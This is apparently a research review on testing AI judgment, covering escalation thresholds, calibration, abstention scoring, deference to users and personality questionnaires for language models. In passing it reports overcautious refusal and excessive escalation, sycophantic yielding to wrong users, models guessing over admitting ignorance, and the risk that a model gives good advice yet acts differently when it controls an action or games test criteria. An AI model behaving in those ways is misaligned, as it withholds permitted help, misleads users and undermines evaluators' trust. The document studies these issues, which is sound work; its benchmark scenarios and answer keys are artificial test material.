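Wise reasoning is hard to test with existing benchmarks. Johnson and colleagues note that work on metacognition in models has focused on the calibration of confidence, which is easier to measure but leaves out most of what wise reasoning involves. They suggest starting with the dilemmas from human wise-reasoning tests and writing new, more detailed versions, so that models can't rely on published examples. Human experts would rate the answers, or other models would if their ratings agreed with the experts'. Some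 dilemmas should concern AI systems themselves, such as whether an AI agent should carry out an ethically debatable request.

They also want raters to assess both the decision and the reasoning that led to it. A model rewarded only for its outputs may learn to give answers that please people for the wrong reasons. They think even a good benchmark would not be enough, because only real use can show how wise a system is, so they recommend introducing such systems slowly.

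### Humble prose and better decisions

Ratings of a model's reasoning can mislead because a model can write humble, many-sided prose without making better decisions. Its training data contain plenty of balanced advice, so it could easily produce something like the highly rated answer about the 15-year-old. Raters may also reward the wrong features of a text. Karvetski and colleagues' raters, for example, gave higher scores to longer explanations. Asking the model to explain its reasoning doesn't solve the problem because, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, such explanations often don't match how the model reached its answer.

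In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) proposes a test designed partly to meet this objection. It gives no credit for cautious wording or lists of affected people unless they influence the decision. It also follows a decision through six stages, some of which add information that should change the advice, while others only add pressure. In Piran's example, a model advises on whether to release research data.

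| Stage | New information | Adequate advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The file contains records of individual participants | Withhold it and propose releasing summary data |
| 1 | The summary passes its checks | Release the summary only |
| 2 | The sponsor demands the original file | Keep to the previous advice |
| 3 | An audit finds that the summary could expose individual records | Pause the release and investigate |
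| 4 | Someone repeats the request more confidently | Keep to the pause |
| 5 | A review approves a corrected summary | Release the corrected summary |

The model should change its advice at stages 1, 3 and 5 and keep it the same at stages 2 and 4. A model that does all this scores 3 out of 3 for updating and 2 out of 2 for stability.

A model that withholds everything at every stage gives adequate advice at stages 0, 3 and 4, so it scores 1 out of 3 for updating. Stability counts only when the previous advice was adequate, which excludes stage 2, so the model scores 1 out of 1 for stability. Its final score is the lower of the two, one third, whereas a simple measure of consistency would give it full marks.

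Raters also score each stage from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, including whether the advice fits the strength of the evidence, takes account of the people affected and weighs long-term consequences. A response that mentions a consideration without using it in the decision scores 1. To score 3, it must build the consideration's main requirements into the decision. The test reports how often a model scores at least 3 on each criterion, along with its rates for updating and stability. An optional overall score equals the lowest of these nine results, so a model can't make up for ignoring an audit by writing well about other people's interests.

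This approach makes it harder to score well through good prose alone, but it again requires an answer key. A panel of six people decides in advance which advice is adequate. Two are specialists, two represent the people affected, and two review ethical or institutional questions. A second team then looks for weaknesses in the key. If different reasonable assumptions lead to different answers, the scenario has several keys and the model gets a separate score on each. Using a panel partly answers Swartwood's objection, since its members judge particular cases and don't need a general rule for good decisions. The scores still depend on who sits on the panel.

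The test also covers only advice that nobody carries out, so a model could advise well but act differently when it controls the release itself. Piran recognises that developers might train models on the test's criteria, and plans to detect this with reworded cases and unfamiliar but acceptable answers. Piran also plans to remove the evidence a model cites and see whether its decision changes.

No model has yet taken the final version of the test. The only real ratings used an earlier set of criteria. Nine evaluators, seven of them physicians, judged six chatbots' advice on five medical emergencies and other clinical cases, completing 71 records. The chatbots did worst on long-term consequences, averaging 2.70 out of 4. Ranking them by average score gave a somewhat different order from ranking them by weakest area, with a correlation of .77. The study had no agreed key for adequate answers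 and couldn't measure updating and stability as the new test does. Piran uses the ratings only to show how much information an average can leave out.

In simulations where two results were nearly tied for lowest, a test with 24 scenarios in each subject area identified the true lowest one only 64% of the time. Small differences in the overall score would therefore mean little.

Piran plans to test whether raters agree with one another and whether the new scores predict good decisions on separate scenarios. The second check includes a test of incremental validity, in which the new scores must improve on predictions from measures that include general ability, calibration and accuracy in forecasting real events. The result would be direct evidence on whether a forecasting score misses part of judgment.

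The study would require 256 scenarios, 24 systems from 12 model families, and up to 1.24 million individual ratings. The number of families matters because related models tend to behave alike and so provide less independent evidence. In a simplified simulation, 12 families gave a 74% chance of detecting a moderate improvement in prediction, compared with 51% for eight.

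## Escalation experiments: does a model know when to defer?

The cardiologist in Johnson and colleagues' example had to decide whether a colleague's view was worth the time it would take to get. A language model has a similar choice when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks such as approving refunds. It can act on its own answer or escalate, passing the decision to a person or a stronger model. In recent experiments, models differed greatly in how readily they escalated, and their confidence in their own answers did not explain the differences.

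### The cost threshold

Suppose a wrong action costs W, asking for help costs A, and the agent has a probability p of being right. If it acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it asks, the cost is A. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)W is less than A, which rearranges to:

Act only if p > 1 − A/W

Say a wrong refund costs a shop £100 and a check by an employee costs £10. The threshold for acting without a check is 1 − 10/100 = 90%. An agent with an 85% chance of being right should ask, because acting would cost £15 on average, which is more than the £10 check. If a wrong refund cost only £20, the threshold would be 50% and the same agent should act.

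The shop can check calibration to see whether the agent is right about 85% of the time when it reports 85% confidence, but the agent still needs to know the threshold for escalating. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of being right on the easy half of requests and an 80% chance on the hard half. The table shows the average cost per request for five agents.

| Agent | Confidence, easy and hard | Threshold used | What it does | Average cost |
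|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, right threshold | 95%, 80% | 90% | Asks about hard requests | £7.50 |
| Calibrated, threshold too low | 95%, 80% | 75% | Never asks | £12.50 |
| Overconfident, right threshold | 99%, 92% | 90% | Never asks | £12.50 |
| Overconfident, cautious threshold | 99%, 92% | 95% | Asks about hard requests | £7.50 |
| Calibrated, same confidence for all | 87.5%, 87.5% | 90% | Always asks | £10.00 |

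The second agent is perfectly calibrated and still wastes £5 per request. A higher threshold fully compensates for the fourth agent's bad calibration, but only because that agent is more confident about the easy requests than the hard ones. The last agent's confidence doesn't separate easy requests from hard ones, so no threshold can make it ask about the right requests.

### Help that may be wrong

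The rule holds only if whoever the agent asks is always right. If the helper is right with probability q, asking costs A plus (1 − q)W on average, and the threshold falls to q − A/W. The refund agent should then act when its own chance of being right is above 85% if the helper is right 95% of the time, or above 60% if the helper is right 70% of the time.

Even this version can mislead, because cases that are hard for the agent are often hard for the helper too. Shaikh (2026, *Knowing When to Ask for Help*) gave 257 programming tasks to a small model and a larger one. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the small model had failed, or 56%. Someone who used 80.9% as q would greatly overestimate the benefit of escalating those tasks.

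Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, avoid the problem by asking how likely it is that help would improve the agent's output. When to ask for help therefore depends on the helper as well as on the agent's confidence. For example, an agent that is unsure of a diagnosis shouldn't consult a clinician who has no further information, but an agent that is fairly sure should still consult one who can run a decisive test.

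### *Act or Escalate?*

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested the escalation decisions of eight models from four families, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

In each trial, the model read a case and made a prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a statistic about similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The statistic gave the model a good idea of how likely it was to be right, so the researchers could study its threshold for escalating separately from its confidence in itself.

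Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each threshold by fitting a straight line to the results and finding the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table applies the threshold rule in reverse to show how much worse than asking a mistake would have to be for that threshold to be the best one.

| Model | Estimated threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
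|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No cost is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No cost is high enough |

The prompts in this part of the experiment didn't mention costs, so no threshold between 0 and 100% was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts in many cases where the old one asked. The company could not have predicted this from the models' size or family, because the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. The two thresholds above 100% are less certain than the others, because they depend on the straight line and several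 models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily.

The researchers then removed the statistic to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 40% of the time without the statistic, the same rate as when the stated accuracy was 85%, they put its self-estimate at 85%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type.

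Self-estimates and thresholds were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and one of the two highest thresholds, so it was both overconfident and very cautious. GPT-5-mini looked almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 on one type of Wikipedia comment.

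The self-estimates are indirect, though. A statistic that mentions errors might itself make a model more cautious. Removing it would then make the model look overconfident even if its estimate of its own accuracy had not changed.

In a fifth task, six of the models could either choose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash or escalate the decision. They escalated between 68% and 98% of these cases when given the accuracy statistic, and about as many without it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as a sensible response to dilemmas with no right answer. It could also be a learned habit of avoiding moral choices, since the statistic made so little difference.

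### Telling a model the costs

In another test, the prompt said that implementing a wrong answer "costs 4× more than escalating", which makes 75% accuracy the threshold for acting. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the model escalated cases below that threshold and acted on cases above it. They also let the models reason for longer.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, correct decisions | GPT-5-mini, correct decisions |
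|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until it could also reason about them, while GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points from the costs alone. The rows without costs don't test judgment fairly, because a model can't apply a cost ratio it hasn't been given. With the costs and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained everything needed to work out the answer.

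Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. If the accuracy is 80% and a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

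However, the training taught the model to do a calculation but not to recognise its own limits. Without the accuracy statistic, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. Overall, about 84% of its decisions were still correct, because a rough guess is good enough when mistakes are trivial or very serious. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters, only 48% to 68% were correct.

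The experiment has two other limits. It counts the recorded human decision as the right answer, so the person asked is right by definition and the models never have to judge whether that person is reliable. It also treats all wrong decisions about whether to ask as equally bad. But if asking costs £1 and a mistake costs £4, acting with a 74% chance of being right costs only 4p more on average than asking, while acting with a 51% chance costs 96p more.

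### The case for putting calibration first

Shaikh argues that better calibration matters more than a better rule for when to escalate. The argument concerns an agent that keeps estimating its chance of success while it works and hands the task to a stronger model if the estimate falls too low. Shaikh proves that, if the threshold is right, the extra cost caused by inaccurate estimates can't exceed:

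W × average gap between the estimated and true probability of success

If a mistake costs £100 and the estimates are off by 3 percentage points on average, the agent loses at most £3 per task compared with an agent with perfect estimates. The loss is usually smaller, because an inaccurate estimate does no harm unless it falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

Shaikh's "calibration" is stricter than usual because the estimate must be close to the true probability for each task, not just right on average. Shaikh therefore recommends judging the estimates by their Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. The extra cost is at most W times the square root of the gap between the agent's Brier score and the best score possible with the same evidence. A gap of 0.0025 would limit the extra cost to £5. This supports using a forecasting score, although here the agent forecasts its own success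 rather than world events.

The limit holds only if the threshold is right. An earlier draft applied it to any threshold, but Shaikh withdrew that claim after finding a counterexample. Suppose a mistake costs £100, asking costs £15 and the helper is right 90% of the time, so the threshold should be 75%. An agent wrongly uses a threshold of 50% and estimates its chance of success at 51% when it is really 49%. It therefore acts, at an expected cost of £51. Asking would have had an expected cost of £25, including the risk that the helper is wrong, so the two-point error in the estimate leads to an expected loss of £26.

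This explains much of the apparent conflict with DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. In Shaikh's system, a designer who knows the costs calculates the threshold, so the remaining losses come from bad estimates. In *Act or Escalate?*, each model made the decision itself, and the models' thresholds varied greatly. The estimates are therefore the main concern for someone building an escalation system, but someone who lets a chatbot decide when to ask also has to consider its threshold.

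Shaikh's simulations show why confident mistakes are the hardest to deal with. When up to 30% of the tasks the agent would fail gave the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Although the agent needed more help, it escalated less often, in 37% of cases instead of 47%.

The programming experiment tested the approach on real models. The small model handed 37% of the tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through its answer. This raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7%, and the two models together produced slightly less text than the small model alone. Deciding only after the small model had finished gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more text than the small model alone. These figures count words from both models equally, but the larger model's words cost more, so the saving in money would be smaller. The experiment covered only one pair of models. It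 also used a threshold chosen to suit the results, so it didn't test the calculated thresholds.

### TypedBench and the cost of decisions

Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, provide separate evidence that bad probabilities can lead to bad decisions even when the costs are known. They tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Other software then uses the probabilities to decide what to do.

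In the hardest task, the model gives a customer's message a priority from 0 to 4, using a rule stated in the prompt. A request for action scores 1, or 2 if the customer can't use the product or money is at stake. The model adds a point if the customer is angry and another if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. An angry enterprise customer who wants to change the email address on the account should get a 3. Because software generates the messages and applies the rule, the right answer is always known and the messages can't have been in any model's training data.

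The penalty is 2 for each level the priority is set too low and 1 for each level it is set too high. The software can either take the most likely answer or use all the probabilities to find the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a model gives level 2 a 60% chance and level 3 a 40% chance. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for choosing level 2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for choosing level 3, so level 3 is the better choice even though it is less likely to be right.

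That reasoning fails if the model is underconfident. If level 2 is right 95% of the time when the model's estimate is 60%, moving to level 3 turns many correct answers into mistakes. The table shows the total cost of 10,000 decisions for four of the six models.

| Model | Most likely answer | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 4,780 | 7,960 |
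| Kev, 4 billion parameters | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 13,580 | 9,860 |

Using the probabilities greatly raised the cost of the two most accurate models' decisions and lowered it for the two smaller Kev models. Costs also fell for the other two models, both versions of a system called Laya, but those savings could be due to chance. A tester who looked only at accuracy would not have predicted this pattern.

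Underconfidence can also make a system too cautious to be useful. In a task about fraudulent emails, a missed attack counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the software should flag any email with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being an attack. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher chance than that, so the software flagged 498 of 500 emails, even though the answers Jev rated most likely were correct about 98% of the time.

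Jev's confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, so a statistical correction might fix much of the problem. Its sensitivity to wording is harder to correct. When Sharma and colleagues reworded the priority rule, Jev's accuracy ranged from 71% to 95%. The accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, a general language model, varied by only seven points but was typically 67%. An escalation threshold that works well with one version of a prompt may therefore fail with another that means the same thing.

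The benchmark also shows that the cost of escalation can depend on how questions are grouped. On the email task, sending the least confident third of one Laya model's answers to Jev closed about half of the accuracy gap between them. But each email came with eight questions, and at least one answer per email was uncertain, so the software would have had to call Jev for every email, removing much of the saving.

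### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The simplest form of deferral is to say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argued that most tests discourage this, because a wrong answer loses no points and a guess might be right. Its own test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), asks difficult factual questions and penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

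The company's best-known figure from this test is the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of a model's answers that are false. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the formula is:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40 = 50%, although only 20% of its responses are false, because the rate excludes questions it answered correctly. A model with 90 right answers, nine wrong ones and one refusal has a rate of 90%. Another with 10 right answers, nine wrong ones and 81 refusals has a rate of 10%, despite giving the same number of false answers.

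In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's models guessed much more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that their rate at maximum reasoning had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

The model with the lowest rate is not necessarily the most useful. Argon was not among the top three on the test's net score, which adds points for right answers and subtracts points for wrong ones. Carbon came first with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Fable got about 68% right and 22% wrong.

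Which of these is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. When a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. For a user who needs 90% certainty, a wrong answer should lose nine points. Under that rule, Carbon would still score above zero and Fable would score far below zero. The net score therefore builds in a 50% threshold, which suits low-stakes uses better than high-stakes ones such as pharmacy.

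### How well people and models know their own accuracy

An agent can escalate its doubtful cases only if it can identify them. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on this skill in five studies. Participants predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified drawings, and answered two sets of unusual trivia questions. They gave their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they would get right overall.

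Neither people nor the chatbots were consistently better calibrated. People got 60.6% of football results right and expected to get 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and expected 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and expected 65.7%.

In the drawing study, participants estimated their scores before and after identifying 20 drawings. People's estimates were more accurate afterwards, with the average error falling from 2.95 drawings to 2.36, but ChatGPT's error rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

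An agent with this fault would be a poor judge of when to ask for help, because failing at a task would not make it less confident. However, two Claude models in the first trivia study estimated their scores more accurately after answering than before, while people did not. The chatbots all date from 2023 to early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

Cash and colleagues also measured whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the drawing study, people scored 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. In the first trivia study, people scored 0.50 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.65. Passing on the questions they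 felt least sure about would have helped those people no more than passing on questions at random. The ability to spot one's own mistakes seems to depend heavily on the task, so a model that escalates well in one job may not do so in another.

### Weight of advice

Asking for advice is only half of the skill, since the person or model must then decide how far to follow it. Psychologists study this in judge–advisor experiments. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the judge moves:

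Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Priya estimates that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, her adviser says 50,000, and she settles on 43,000. She moved 3,000 of the 10,000 toward the adviser's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. People in these experiments usually give advice less weight than their own opinion, even when they have no reason to think they know more than the adviser.

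The best weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If Priya and her adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, which halves her expected squared error. A weight of 0.3 reduces it by 42%, and adopting the advice completely doesn't reduce it at all.

If the adviser's errors are typically twice as large as Priya's, the best weight falls to 0.2. Giving both estimates equal weight would then increase her expected squared error by 25%. A good judge therefore gives better advisers more weight. A tester could check whether a model does this by giving it the same advice from sources with different track records, which would reveal much more than its average weight.

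### Why a test must penalise too much deference

A model can avoid mistakes by never deciding anything. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. That model would get full marks on a test that counts only wrong actions, even though it would be useless.

Kiyani and colleagues measure both how often the agent acts alone when help would have improved its output and how often it asks for help. The second measure is needed because an agent that always asks would score perfectly on the first. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash decide when to seek help with medical cases, database questions, household plans and mathematics, it asked much more often than their own method did. It ignored useful help no less often, so many of its requests were unnecessary.

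In real use, an agent gets no feedback on whether help would have made a difference in the cases where it didn't ask. Kiyani and colleagues' method deals with this by having the agent ask in a small random share of the cases where help seems unnecessary. A tester can solve the problem more easily by running every case both with and without help.

Models can also defer too much by giving way to a user who is wrong. The user may be no better placed to answer than the model, even if deferring looks like humility. When Kim and colleagues asked leading questions, the models tended to choose whichever answer the question suggested, which is a mild version of this problem. Pressure can be stronger in a conversation, where a user can reject a correct answer and insist on a false one.

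A test of whether a model knows when to defer has to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then disputes every answer, proposing the right answer to the 20 the model got wrong and a wrong answer to the other 80.

| How the model responds | Final score on the 20 it got wrong | Final score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
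| Always gives way | 20 out of 20 | 20 |
| Never gives way | 0 out of 20 | 80 |
| Gives way on 15 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 | 15 out of 20 | 87 |

The model that gives way most often would rank first on the 20 mistaken answers alone, and the one that gives way least often would rank first on the 80 correct answers alone. If users in practice were right in most disputes, a model that always gave way would also score well on the full set, so the tester should report the two groups separately.

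Some disputes are about preferences rather than facts. If a user wants a shorter letter or a riskier holiday, the choice is the user's, and a model that keeps objecting is unhelpful. If the user insists that two medicines are safe to combine when they are not, the model should keep its answer unless the user offers new evidence. To score both cases fairly, the tester must decide in advance which questions are the user's to settle.

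## Personality and attitude tests: does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

Many of the tests described so far were validated on people, and a model's score may not mean the same thing as a person's. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in personality and attitude questionnaires.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists often describe the answer to a test question with a simple equation:

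x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the score on the question and η is the underlying quality, such as carefulness. The loading, λ, is how much the score rises when the quality rises by one unit. The intercept, τ, is the expected score when the quality is zero, and ε is random noise. Researchers can't observe η directly, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations among many answers.

A test has measurement invariance if its questions relate to the quality it measures in the same way in two groups. Under the formal definition in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), test-takers with the same level of the quality must have the same distribution of scores, regardless of group.

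Suppose people and models rate the statement "I double-check my work" from 1 to 5, and true carefulness runs from 0 to 10. The models tend to agree with anything favourable about themselves, so their expected rating at zero carefulness is higher (a higher intercept) and rises less with each point of carefulness (a lower loading).

| Group | Score, ignoring noise | Score if carefulness is 5 | Carefulness if the score is 4 |
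|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 + 0.4η | 3 | 7.5 |
| Models | 3 + 0.2η | 4 | 5 |

A person who scores 4 is much more careful than a model with the same score. If both had a carefulness of 5, the model would score one point higher than the person.

Even with equal loadings, the higher intercept would raise every model's score. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore requires equal intercepts as well, or an equivalent condition for rating scales, before anyone compares the average scores of people and models. Comparisons between models may need the same check.

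### The Big Five in models

The best-known personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave one of these questionnaires to three models. The models often agreed with opposite statements. For example, a model might agree both that it is an introvert and that it is an extrovert. This bias was up to 1.5 points on the answer scale.

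A model that agrees with opposite statements can still get a normal-looking score. If it gives 4 out of 5 to both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", the scorer reverses the second answer to 2, and the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are also close to the middle of the scale, so similar averages are poor evidence that a model has a human-like personality.

In people, answers about the same trait correlate and form five groups. The models' answers in the 2023 study did not form these groups, even where Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was high. A model that describes itself more favourably on some runs than on others can produce a high alpha, because its flattering answers rise and fall together, whatever trait they concern.

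*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), by members of the same group, also found that loadings in models differed substantially from those in people. Sühr and colleagues later ran a Big Five questionnaire 100 times on GPT-4, treating each run as a separate test-taker, and compared the loadings with published results from 470 people. In people, a statement about being inventive had a loading of .60 on openness, so openness explained about 36% of the variation in answers (.60 squared). In GPT-4, the loading was .25, so openness explained only about 6%, and the statement loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (.24).

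This example is weaker evidence than it seems from the numbers. The runs differed only through randomness in GPT-4's answers, which is very different from the variation between 100 people. The researchers also had to exclude 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 answered them identically on every run. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they had also tried other ways of creating variation, such as giving models different personas, and still found no invariance.

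Other researchers reported better results. According to Contreras, Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models and found correlations of about .80 to .90 between the largest chat models' trait scores and established human benchmarks. Assigning a model a different personality also changed its writing as expected. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) say in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that the test was highly reliable and valid for eight of the 18 models.

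Jung and colleagues object that the study created its "sample" by adding random personas to the prompts, so the results may depend on the personas chosen. A model told that it is shy can describe itself as shy and also write like a shy person. The questionnaire can therefore detect an assigned character, which is useful for building role-playing chatbots. But the results are weak evidence about a model that hasn't been assigned a character.

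A model's scores can also be stable without reflecting a stable personality. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores barely changed over about four months and two versions of the model, but the researchers could shift them by asking the model to play a character.

### Attitude tests and behaviour

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and moral values, without personas, and checked whether the scores predicted behaviour.

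They first tested reliability. When they reworded the questions, most models' answers were about as consistent as those of 144 people. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about as many answers on average, which is harder to excuse because the questions stayed the same. Consistency also varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, barely more than the 17% expected from choosing at random among six options, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86%.

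On the racism test, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, kept all its answers when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, but changed every one when the options were in reverse order. It was probably choosing options by their position rather than their content.

The scores correlated with one another as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47). This kind of evidence supports construct validity, but with only 17 models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

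The researchers measured behaviour by asking the models to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to US cities, and advise on moral dilemmas. They excluded one model that couldn't follow the instructions. Among the other 16, the test scores had negative or only weakly positive correlations with the matching behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but by the researchers' measure its letters were the most stereotyped.

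However, that measure has a serious flaw. It counts words from lists of stereotypically male and female terms, and the published female list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore counts as more stereotypically female than one that praises "his work". If the researchers used the list as published, letters about a man and a woman that differ only in their pronouns would look sexist, and we can conclude little from the lack of a link with the questionnaire.

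The housing task is a better test, but it may partly measure knowledge of neighbourhoods. Gemma 3 1B recommended equally prosperous neighbourhoods to Black and white users, perhaps because it didn't know which ones were prosperous. Larger models in the same family tended to recommend poorer areas to Black users, even though they scored lower for racism on the questionnaire. Whatever the cause, a low racism score did not guarantee equal treatment. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about race or sex may trigger a model's safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter or a place to live may not.

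### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires might fail because they cover qualities that models don't have. Contreras tested this by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times.

Factor analysis of the answers produced five qualities. Contreras called them responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (keeping to the request and withholding opinions), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence) and verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers). Deference here does not mean passing a decision to someone better placed to make it. The final 100 questions had high internal consistency, with an alpha of at least .93 for every quality.

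Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five qualities, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows how closely the people's ratings matched both the AI judges' ratings and the models' descriptions of themselves.

| Quality | Correlation with self-descriptions | Correlation with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
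| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

The average correlation with self-descriptions has a 95% confidence interval of −.07 to .18, which rules out a moderate link overall. The results for single qualities are much less certain, because there were only 25 models and some were closely related. The deference result is especially weak evidence, since people and AI judges hardly agreed about which models were deferential.

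The guardedness result is more convincing. People and AI judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match these ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even for verbosity, the models' self-descriptions barely predicted how many words they wrote (.12).

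On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A researcher who used only AI judges to check the questionnaire would have concluded that it worked. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), but it is a good reason to include human raters when validating a test.

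### The case for AI-specific tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to replace human tests with tests made for AI. They compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

Part of their argument is that psychologists choose questions and work out how to score them using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Even among people, a test may not work outside that population, which is why nobody gives a university entrance exam to young children.

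A model may also lack the quality being tested. Anxiety in people involves feelings and a body, and a model may have nothing equivalent. Sühr and colleagues argue that if a test fails to show invariance, its scores cannot support a comparison between models and people, whether the fault lies in the questions or in the idea of personality. They don't claim to prove that models lack personality.

Researchers designing a personality test for models would start by finding out how models differ from one another and then define qualities that describe those differences. They have some advantages over psychologists. They can change a model's training or the order of the answer options and observe the effect, and they can repeat a test without the model remembering it.

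It is unclear whether one model should count as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built from the same few originals. New models appear so quickly that a test could be out of date before anyone finishes validating it.

Contreras's results show that writing questions specifically for AI is not enough. The questionnaire measured qualities found in models, but most of its scores still didn't predict behaviour. This suggests that the problem lies at least partly in asking models to describe themselves. The results don't refute Sühr and colleagues, who also want new tests to be validated.

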